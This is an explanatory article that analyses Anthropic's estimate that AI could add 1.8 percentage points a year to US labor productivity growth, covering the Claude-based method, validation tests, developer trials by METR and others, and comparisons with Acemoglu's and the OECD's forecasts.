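# Anthropic's estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth

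## What did the study find, and what does the 1.8-point figure mean?

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory calculated that the AI models of late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years. Both work at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. They had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how much time each conversation had saved, and then scaled the savings up to the whole US economy. The PDF is dated 5 November 2025 and the web version 25 November.

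The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the handbook behind the official US figures, defines labor productivity as the quantity of goods and services produced divided by the hours worked to produce them. Better technology, better management and more skilled workers all raise it. Buying more equipment does too. A baker with a second oven makes more loaves an hour, even if nobody has found a better way to bake. Economists therefore also use total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with labor and capital combined. TFP counts the second oven as an input, so the extra loaves it makes possible don't raise TFP.

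Tamkin and McCrory estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and 1.1 points to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. The labor productivity figure is higher because they assume that firms will invest more once AI has made them more efficient, giving each worker more capital. TFP growth averaged 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024, so another 1.1 points would lift it slightly above the 1.6% average of the internet boom, from 1995 to 2004.

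The study extends the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude across tasks, industries and places. The index could count tasks but not measure their size. Tamkin and McCrory give the example of a software developer who uses Claude for ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) in a day. If nine are minor edits to documentation and one changes critical infrastructure, the count is nearly useless as a guide to economic value, and hours are a better one. Tamkin told TIME that he and McCrory also wanted to help prepare the world for the economic upheavals AI may bring.

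### How much time Claude saved on single tasks

The conversations came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, including those of users on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's researchers used Clio, a tool that has Claude analyze anonymized transcripts to produce aggregate results for them. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. The time saving is the difference between the two estimates as a share of the time without AI. Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation, with tasks like "interpreting financial data" listed under financial analysts.

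Claude estimated that the average task would have taken a professional 1.4 hours without AI and cost about $55 in wages. Its estimates were sometimes extreme, including years of work or millions of dollars for some programming tasks. To limit the effect of these outliers, Tamkin and McCrory took the median estimate for each O*NET task and then averaged the medians, giving more weight to tasks with more conversations.

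The headline time saving is about 80%, a fivefold speedup, so a job of 84 minutes takes about 17. The study also reports two medians that are easy to confuse, a saving of 84% across conversations and 81% across O*NET tasks. The first includes every conversation, so tasks that people often bring to Claude count for more. When savings are this large, a small difference in time saved is a large difference in speed. A saving of 81% is a speedup of 5.3 times, and 84% is a speedup of 6.3 times.

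The estimated time savings for most tasks fall between 50% and 95%, with the peak between 80% and 90%. Curriculum development has a saving of 96%, as Claude estimated that the work takes 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it. Compiling information from reports saves about 95%, which makes sense because a language model can read and extract text far faster than a person can. Writing invoices, memos and similar documents saves 87%. Checking diagnostic images saves only 20%, and Anthropic suggests this is probably because an expert already does it quickly. Savings also vary across broader groups of work, from 90% for healthcare assistance to 56% for hardware problems.

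The size of the tasks varies at least as much as the savings. People brought Claude management tasks that would have taken 2.0 hours on average and legal tasks that would have taken 1.8, while food preparation tasks, such as planning or pricing a menu, would have taken half an hour or less. The gap in labor cost is wider still because wages also differ. The average management task would have cost $133 in professional labor, the average legal task $119, and the average food preparation task $8. Major occupational groups with higher pay tend to have longer tasks (the correlation is 0.8), so the dollar value of the time saved is concentrated in well-paid office work.

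Claude estimated how long each task took with AI and would have taken without it. No one timed the work, and Claude could see only the conversation. If a user spent another hour checking a contract clause or rewriting a lesson plan, the transcript would not show it. For this reason, Anthropic accepts that the savings probably overstate the current effect "to at least some degree."

### Which occupations supply the gain

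To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory weighted the gain on each task by its share of working time in its occupation and by that occupation's share of all US wages. An occupation therefore contributes a lot if it employs many people at good pay and if Claude's users ask for help with much of its work. Software developers meet both conditions and account for almost a fifth of the total. The last column below shows how much of the 1.8 points each share represents.

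| Occupation | Share of the economy-wide gain | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 19% | 0.34 |
| General and operations managers | about 6% | 0.11 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 5% | 0.09 |
| Customer service representatives | 4% | 0.07 |
| Secondary school teachers | 3% | 0.05 |
| All other occupations | about 63% | 1.13 |

Restaurants, construction, retail and healthcare delivery add little to the estimate, mainly because few of their tasks appeared in the 100,000 conversations, and Tamkin and McCrory assigned a gain of zero to every task that did not appear. They call this conservative, and for much of the work it must be about right, since a chat assistant can't lay bricks or carry plates. But a zero means only that the task was absent from the sample, since nobody tested whether AI could help with it. They acknowledge that the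 sample probably misses some rarer uses, and it includes only conversations from Claude.ai.

The same unevenness appears within single occupations. Software developers use Claude to write, test and document programs, but the researchers saw no meaningful use of it for coordinating system installation or supervising other engineers. Teachers use it to plan lessons but still run after-school clubs and enforce classroom rules themselves.

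### What the figure claims

The 1.8 percentage points would be added to the economy's existing annual rate of productivity growth. Tamkin and McCrory compare this gain with two baselines for US labor productivity growth: 1.8% a year since 2019 and 2.1% a year since 1947. Added to the more recent baseline, the AI gain would bring growth to 3.6% a year, which is why Anthropic writes of a doubling. An hour of work that produces $100 of output today would produce about $120 in ten years at 1.8% annual growth and about $142 at 3.6%.

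In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth since the fourth quarter of 2019 at 1.8% a year, the figure the study uses. With another year of data, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in September, puts the average at 2.1%, the same as the rate since 1947. The bureau also reported 2.1% growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An extra 1.8 points would now raise growth from 2.1% to 3.9%, somewhat less than double.

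The estimate depends on several assumptions. Tamkin and McCrory take Claude's time estimates as given. They hold AI models, and people's skill in using them, fixed for ten years at the level of their sample, and they assume that the whole US economy will have adopted Claude or something like it by the end of that period. The annual figure depends heavily on how long adoption takes, because the method produces a total gain that they then spread over those years. Over twenty years, the same total would come to 0.9 points a year.

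TIME noted that the estimate also assumes workers use the time they save to do more work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a paid hour as an hour worked even when part of it goes on a coffee break. If an employee finishes a memo in ten minutes instead of an hour and idles for the other fifty, measured output per hour does not change.

Tamkin and McCrory do not expect these conditions to hold. They describe the calculation as an exercise in what might follow from current patterns of use, "not a prediction" of the most likely outcome. They think models will keep improving quickly, which could make 1.8 points roughly a lower bound, but they grant that uneven adoption might hold the real gain below that in the short term. The calculation also excludes any acceleration of scientific research and the gains companies might make by reorganizing themselves around AI. Anthropic economists Appel,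 Massenkoff and colleagues lowered the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026.

The figure also describes labor productivity rather than growth in the whole economy. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told TIME that in models of this kind, labor productivity growth would typically equal GDP growth if the supply of labor stayed fixed. But if AI put many people out of work, output per hour could climb while total output grew much less. McCrory said the two had not yet looked specifically at how far AI is displacing workers.

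### Two misreadings

The 1.8 percentage points would come on top of the study's baseline growth rate, which is also 1.8% a year. Some readers have mistaken the figure for the total growth rate. PYMNTS, in *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, reported that AI could help accelerate growth "to 1.8% annually", which would mean no change from the baseline and would contradict the headline's "nearly double". Anthropic's own wording makes this mistake easy, because the company writes that AI could increase productivity growth "by 1.8%" when it means percentage points. Taken literally, a 1.8% increase would raise the growth rate from 1.8% to 1.83%.

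The 80% time saving applies only to the tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, presumably ones where they expected it to help. A teacher who plans a lesson in a fifth of the time still teaches it at the usual speed. If AI cut the time for everything Americans do at work by 80%, output per hour would rise fivefold, which over ten years would mean growth of about 17% a year. An extra 1.8 points a year over the same period would leave output per hour about 19% higher than it would otherwise have been.

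## Can Claude judge how much time it saves?

Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates of how long the work would take without AI, but not its estimates of how long people spent using AI. The 80% time saving is based on both.

### The two prompts

Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude the transcript of each conversation and asked how many hours "a competent professional" would need to do the same work, assuming that person had the right skills, all the relevant background and the necessary tools. In a separate prompt, they asked how many minutes the user had spent, and told Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time to think, review the output and try again. Each time, Claude wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then a single number.

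The prompt for time without AI concerns a hypothetical professional, while the prompt for time with AI concerns the actual user. If a shop owner drafts a lease with Claude in half an hour, the method compares that with a lawyer's time, although the shop owner might have needed days alone or never have tried. If the user is a lawyer who writes leases every week, the method overstates the saving, because that lawyer would be faster than a merely competent one. Anthropic also notes that the comparison leaves out the effort of hiring a professional and explaining the job, and any difference in quality between Claude's work and a professional's.

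The estimate of the user's time has a bigger problem. Claude is prompted to count time spent outside the conversation on carrying out suggestions or running code, if it is directly relevant to the task, but it can't see any of that time and has to guess. Tamkin and McCrory concede that they also miss any later session in which the user returns to the work. Small omissions matter because the time with AI is so short. If an 84-minute job takes 17 minutes with Claude, another 20 minutes of checking and rewriting would cut the saving from 80% to 56%.

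Some of the checking falls to colleagues, whose review time would not appear in the programmer's transcript. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. After AI agents arrived, which can carry out multi-step programming work, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study is observational and covers only software.

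### Two tests of the time without AI

Tamkin and McCrory tested whether the wording of the prompt mattered by asking Claude in several ways how long the work would take without AI, for example for an "employee with appropriate skills" or a "skilled professional". They ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. (They were calculated on the logarithms of the times, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.) Claude's estimates are therefore consistent across these wordings, but they could still all be wrong.

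To compare Claude's estimates with real work, Anthropic used tickets from open-source software projects, each describing a bug to fix or a feature to add. Developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then tracked the actual time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the time for 1,000 of these tasks from the title and description alone.

| Who estimated the time | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on logged times |
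|---|---|---|
| The developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten worked examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation depends only on how well an estimator orders the tasks from shortest to longest, while the measure based on logged times also reflects how far apart they are. Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are "only slightly worse" than the developers' own. That is fair for the ordering but less so for the logged times, where the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for about 21%. The developers had an advantage, though, because they knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, so newer models may improve further.

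The test covers only software, so Claude's time estimates for lesson plans, legal memos and market research remain unchecked. The setup also differs from the main study's. For the tickets, Claude saw a short description of work nobody had done yet and had to answer with only a number. In the main study, it saw a whole conversation, including the finished output, and reasoned before answering. The extra information may well help, but nobody has compared its estimates there with tracked times.

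A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high overall. If Claude doubled every estimate, both correlations would stay the same, but the time saving would change. If the work takes half as long without AI as Claude thinks, and the estimate of the user's time with AI is right, an 80% saving becomes 60% and a fivefold speedup becomes 2.5-fold. Tamkin and McCrory found that Claude tended to overestimate. It also compressed the range, giving short tasks too much time and long tasks too little. These errors could partly cancel out if Claude also overestimates the time users spend with it, but no test covers that time.

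People can make the same mistake. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported a randomized trial for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks where AI was allowed and 0.59 for the others, so they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. But they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed. Even afterward, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

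### What randomized trials and field studies found

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that earlier trials typically found smaller savings than theirs. They list 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, along with a slowdown, and suggest that unseen work or older AI models may explain the gap. They describe all four percentages as time savings, but some of the studies measured output. A worker who gets 14% more done per hour spends about 12% less time on each task.

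The 56% matches what Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues found in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex model. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. These programmers guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, so people do not always exaggerate how much AI helps them.

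The 40% comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and offered half of them ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 16, and graders who did not know who had used AI rated the work more highly. Most of those who used it handed in its text with little or no editing, which they could do because the tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expect fact-checking to reduce the savings in real jobs. However, about a fifth of those offered ChatGPT did not use it, and some people in the control group did, so the 40% understates the effect of using it.

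The 26% probably comes from a field experiment by Cui and colleagues at three organizations. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, puts their result at roughly half the Copilot figure and reports that less experienced developers gained most. Such field experiments usually count output, such as completed tasks. Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can rise without any gain in productivity if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

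The 14% is a gain in output per hour. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,179 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and counted the issues they resolved per hour. The study was not a randomized trial, although Anthropic lists it as one. The assistant was a GPT tool, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2023). Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain at 15% in the version published in 2025.

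| Study | Work | AI used | Result | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One coding exercise | Copilot with Codex, 2022 | 56% less time | −56% |
| Noy and Zhang | Short writing tasks | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, 2023 | 40% less time | −40% |
| Cui and colleagues (probable match) | Software development | Coding tools of 2022–2024 | 26% more output | about −21% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support | GPT-based assistant | 14% more issues resolved per hour | about −12% |
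| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own open-source projects | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 19% more time | +19% |

All of these results involve models that were already out of date when Anthropic published its estimate, so they can't show that 80% was wrong for the models of late 2025. They do show that time savings depend heavily on the setting. The largest savings come from short, self-contained exercises, while the slowdown comes from projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and with which the developers had five years' experience. Those developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this setting and think that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

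METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new developers. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

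METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which fits this explanation.

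The same selection effect therefore biases the two methods in opposite directions. People bring Claude the jobs they expect it to speed up and keep those jobs out of an experiment that might forbid AI, so Anthropic's sample has too many of them and METR's has too few. The growth calculation needs the average saving across all instances of a task, which probably lies somewhere between the two methods' estimates, a wide range for software.

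METR has since tried designs that don't require anyone to give up AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot published in November, gave all participants the same programming problem and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Since both groups had AI, the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working alone, but it suggests that trial results go out of date quickly.

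### METR's test of the same approach

Amy Deng of METR applied Anthropic's approach to METR's staff in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (February 2026). Deng used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated from condensed transcripts how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the same work without AI.

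Deng measured the time people spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several sessions were running. This is more reliable than having Claude guess, though it misses the time when someone reads code for half an hour without typing. Deng also instructed the judge to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, or for chores that exist only because of AI, such as configuring agents. Anthropic's prompt has no such instruction.

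The seven people's speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, or time savings of 33% to 92%. The median speedup was 3.9 times, a saving of 74%. Anthropic's fivefold speedup is well within this range, but this is weak support for it, because both studies rely on a model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and both include only work that people chose to do with AI.

Deng checked the judge against 34 estimates by METR staff, most of them about their own transcripts. The correlation between the logarithms of the times was 0.83, and the judge was typically within a factor of two or three of the staff estimates. Deng sets this correlation beside Claude's 0.46 on software tickets, but the two are not really comparable, because Anthropic compared Claude with tracked times and Deng compared the judge with people's estimates.

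In most of the 34 cases, the judge gave a longer time than the human did. Deng also asked several staff members how much faster they had worked with Claude Code on particular days, and every answer was below the method's figure. Developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, so figures higher than even the staff's own estimates suggest that the method overstates the speedup.

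Deng offers several reasons for this. The judge tends to count a task as a success if the user quits without complaining. It reads each transcript separately, so when someone retries a failed job in a new session, it may count the work twice. People also mostly work in their own specialty, where they are faster than a generic experienced engineer. In the most extreme transcript, a user typed two messages asking for an evaluation of 23 software tools, and the judge estimated that the work would take 785 minutes without AI, which implied a 196-fold speedup.

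Deng calls the results a "soft upper bound" on the productivity gain for these reasons, and because people also use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. The figures also cover only part of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends four more in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. The bound is soft because AI might speed up other work even more, although Deng doubts it did for these seven people.

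Trials can err in the other direction. METR's 2025 trial assigned and timed tasks one by one, but a programmer can have several agents work on different tasks at once. In METR's second trial, some developers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. Deng concludes that trials that ignore this parallel work may understate what AI can do. The person with the largest speedup in Deng's study, 11.6 times, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at a time, and nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. But the study had only seven people, and the link between running more agents and larger speedups is only a correlation. The extra tasks may also be worth less than the ones people would have done anyway.

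## How do savings on single tasks become 1.8 points of growth a year?

Tamkin and McCrory scale up the savings with Hulten's theorem, a standard tool for adding up efficiency gains across an economy. Under the theorem, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about the size of the gain times the value of the activity's output as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales worth 2% of GDP becomes 10% more efficient, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The theorem assumes a competitive economy without distortions and is less accurate for large gains.

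When the activity is a task that people do, its weight is the task's share of all wages multiplied by labor's share of national income. Anthropic leaves out labor's share at first, which gives the gain in labor productivity:

gain in labor productivity = sum over all tasks of (task's share of US wages × ln speedup)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is 0.69 for a twofold speedup, 1.61 for a fivefold one and 2.30 for a tenfold one. Tasks missing from the sample get a speedup of 1, whose logarithm is zero.

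### Where the weights come from

Tamkin and McCrory calculated each occupation's share of US wages from May 2024 federal statistics. They multiplied the number of people in the occupation by their average wage, then divided by total wages for all occupations.

Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude all the O*NET tasks of an occupation and asked how many hours a typical worker spends on each. They then rescaled the answers to add up to a full working week. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. If an occupation with that split earned 1% of all US wages, writing and maintaining code would have a weight of 0.23%. A fivefold speedup on that task would then add 0.37% to national labor productivity, or about 0.04 points a year for ten years.

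Anthropic calls these time shares "only approximate", and neither of its two tests of Claude's estimates covered them. O*NET has survey data on how often workers perform each task. Anthropic used that data in January 2026 to measure how much of each job Claude can do, but still used Claude's time shares for the growth calculation.

### The calculation in one line

Anthropic does not state what share of wages the observed tasks account for, but METR puts it at around 11%. If all those tasks become five times faster, the productivity gain is 0.11 × 1.61 (the natural log of 5) ≈ 0.177, or about 1.8 points a year over ten years.

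The logarithm roughly doubles the estimate. If people kept doing the same work as before, the 11 hours out of every 100 that they spent on the faster tasks would shrink to 2.2, and the whole job would take 91.2 hours. Output per hour would rise by less than 10%, about half of the 19% that Anthropic's figure implies. The other half comes from people doing more of the tasks that AI has made faster. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) explain in *Formal Uplift* that using Hulten's formula amounts to assuming that when the time a task takes falls by 1%, people want 1% more of it. Programmers who write code five times as fast would therefore still spend 23% of their week on it and write five times as much.

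### From labor productivity to TFP

Tamkin and McCrory multiply the 1.8-point gain in labor productivity by 0.6, labor's share of national income, to get a gain of about 1.1 points in total factor productivity (TFP), the efficiency of all inputs together. (The share looks like 0.64 on the web page, but the 4 is a footnote mark.) The other 40% of income goes to the owners of capital such as computers, offices and machinery. TFP rises by less than labor productivity because the calculation counts only the savings on labor.

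Labor productivity rises further because firms respond by investing. When workers get more done, an extra machine or office earns more, so firms add capital until its return falls back to the old level. Economists call this capital deepening. In the standard model, capital ends up growing as fast as output, so it contributes 0.4 × 1.8 ≈ 0.7 points on top of the 1.1 from TFP.

### How much of the economy the sample covers

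Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation in January with a million Claude.ai conversations, ten times as many as before, and again got 1.8 points. A larger sample includes many more rare tasks, so the researchers had to decide how often a task must appear to count. They chose a cut-off of 200 conversations, or 0.02% of the sample, because, according to a footnote, it reproduces the earlier result, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When they counted every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimated gain was roughly 5 points a year, which would raise output per hour by about 65% over a decade.

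One argument for the higher cut-off of 0.02% is that it treats rare tasks in much the same way as the original calculation. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic never analyzes tasks with fewer than 15 conversations, and 15 out of 100,000 is 0.015%. But a privacy rule has nothing to do with how much of the economy AI can speed up, so there was no particular reason to trust the original coverage either.

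The underlying problem is that the method treats coverage as all or nothing. A task with 199 conversations adds nothing, while one with 200 is credited with its full time saving for every American who does it. Fifteen conversations in a million show that somebody uses Claude for a task, but they are weak evidence that it would help everyone in the occupation. So the 5-point figure is not a better estimate, though it shows that the choice of how to treat rare tasks can nearly triple the result.

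The January report also applied the method to a million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. These records covered fewer tasks but showed larger speedups, and the result was again 1.8 points. This agreement is somewhat more informative because the researchers had set the cut-off to match the Claude.ai result, though it still depends on that cut-off.

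### Adoption everywhere within ten years

AI use at work is common but mostly light, so universal adoption is still a long way off. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). Software developers supply almost a fifth of the estimated gain, so adoption is probably furthest along where the estimate depends on it most.

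Earlier technologies did not reach all workers within a decade. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, by Arnon at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, compares AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after each of those earlier technologies came to the mass market, 40% to 50% of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed sharply. Generative AI has spread somewhat faster so far. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, projects that between 30% and about 60% of US firms will use AI in their core business by 2034.

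Anthropic's estimated gain is proportional to adoption, so if AI reached half of the relevant work by the end of the decade, the estimate would fall from 1.8 points a year to 0.9.

The method compares full adoption with no AI, but 35.9% of US workers were already using generative AI by December 2025, according to a survey cited in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). Some of the gain had presumably happened by then, so less than the full amount was left for the next ten years.

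### Models that stop improving

Holding AI fixed at its late-2025 level lowers the estimate. That assumption was out of date almost immediately, since Anthropic collected its data before it released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, in hours of human work. Anthropic cites 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 for Opus 4.5, which is now a year old. In METR's pilot of November 2026, people using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5.

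Because the gain depends on the logarithm of the speedup, doubling the speedup does not double the gain. If the typical speedup rose from fivefold to tenfold, the gain would rise from 1.8 to 2.5 points. If AI became useful for 22% of the economy, measured by wages, rather than 11%, the gain would double to about 3.5 points. Better models would therefore add most by taking on work that people did not use Claude for in 2025.

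In an experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 AI models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by about 8%. If that continued for ten years, Anthropic's fivefold speedup would become about 11.5-fold, and the gain would reach 2.7 points a year with no increase in coverage. The participants used chatbots with little access to other software, so the trend may not hold for today's agents.

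### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem to estimate AI's effect on TFP from the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on each (Acemoglu, 2025, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*). He found that AI would raise TFP by at most about 0.66% over a decade, while Anthropic's figure comes to more than 10% over the same period.

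Acemoglu starts with the 19.9% of tasks that AI could do and assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of them, or 4.6% of all tasks. He puts the saving on each task at 27%, the average of the 14% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer support and the 40% that Noy and Zhang found in writing.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Anthropic's figure relative to Acemoglu's |
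|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 times |
| Gain on each task | 0.27 | 1.61 (ln 5) | 6.0 times |
| Labor's share of income | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.05 times |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 10.6% | 15 times |

(Multiplying the rounded inputs gives 0.7%, slightly more than Acemoglu's published result.)

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the gain on each task, which is about six times as large in Anthropic's calculation as in Acemoglu's. A factor of three comes from the evidence, since Anthropic estimates a saving of 80% and Acemoglu uses 27%. The remaining factor of two comes from the formula. Acemoglu enters the saving itself and Anthropic enters the logarithm of the speedup, which makes little difference for a saving of 27% (0.27 against 0.31) but doubles the gain for a saving of 80% (0.80 against 1.61). If Tamkin and McCrory had used Acemoglu's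 27% with their own formula and coverage, they would have got about 0.35 points of labor productivity growth a year instead of 1.8. The accuracy of the 80% therefore matters more than any other difference between the two calculations.

The difference in coverage may be smaller than it looks. Arnon argues that Acemoglu misread the ratings behind the 19.9%. The researchers who produced them had sorted tasks into bands by how much of the work AI could do, and gave the 50% to 90% band a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half the work and left the band out. Arnon includes it, gives more weight to tasks that AI could do almost entirely, and finds that AI could affect 40% of labor income. If firms automate 23% of that, the affected share is 9.2%, not far from Anthropic's 11%.

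The 23% is harder to judge. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, gives the example of a paralegal who saves five minutes on a short drafting job but loses them in setup and checking. Tamkin and McCrory don't subtract this kind of lost time, since people who use Claude for a task have evidently decided it is worth the trouble. That is reasonable for those people, but the calculation also applies their savings to everyone else who does the same task.

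Adhikari concludes that Acemoglu and Anthropic agree on coverage, at 18% to 20% of wages, and that almost the whole gap between their estimates comes from the speedups, which Adhikari puts at 9 to 12 times for Anthropic. But these numbers give much more than 1.8 points a year. A ninefold speedup on 18% of wages gives 4.0 points, and a twelvefold speedup on 20% gives 5.0. Even a fivefold speedup on 18% would give 2.9. The range of 4 to 5 is close to what Anthropic got when it counted rare tasks, so Adhikari's coverage may include tasks that the 1.8-point figure leaves out. An average speedup also overstates the gain in a formula that uses logarithms, because a few extreme cases pull the average up. Two equally important tasks with speedups of 2 and 20 average 11, but they contribute only as much as two tasks with speedups of 6.3.

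### How the figure compares with other forecasts

Anthropic places its estimate toward the upper end of recent ones and cites work from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The main scenarios in the OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) reach 0.9 points of labor productivity growth a year, half of Anthropic's figure. A later study of the G7 by the OECD economists raised the top of the range for the United States to 1.3 points. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) puts the contribution to total factor productivity growth at up to 0.9 points.

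| Estimate | TFP growth, points a year | Labor productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.07 | about 0.1 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | about 0.15 on average to 2035, with a peak of 0.2 | not given |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 (OECD) | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 study (OECD) | not given | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 | not given |
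| Anthropic | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Merali | about 1.8 | not given |

In the G7 study, Filippucci and colleagues assume a gain of only 30% on each task, but they expect AI to help with much more of the economy than Anthropic observed, including 50% to 80% of tasks in fields such as finance and software. They also count the whole gain toward TFP, because someone who finishes a job sooner also frees up a computer and a desk. Their estimate is lower than it would be with full adoption, because they assume adoption of 30% to 60%. At the same adoption, Anthropic's 1.8 points would become 0.5 to 1.1, well within the OECD range.

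The 2024 study also accounts for an effect that Anthropic's estimate leaves out because its weights are fixed. If AI makes only a few industries more productive, people may soon have all they want of those industries' products. The prices of those products fall, the industries that AI barely helps become a larger share of GDP, and overall growth slows.

Merali's 1.8 matches Anthropic's headline number only by coincidence, since it is an estimate of TFP growth that depends on models continuing to improve. It also looks too high. Merali uses Acemoglu's formula, drops the 23% discount because AI costs so little relative to professional wages, and enters a gain of 175% on each task. But 175% is the rise in output per minute, and the formula's input should be the share of cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less time. Using 64% lowers the result from 1.8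 points a year to 0.7, or to 1.1 with the logarithm that Anthropic uses. The 175% is also Merali's projection for the middle of the decade, and using the projected speedup for the decade's final year would raise the logarithmic result to 1.6.

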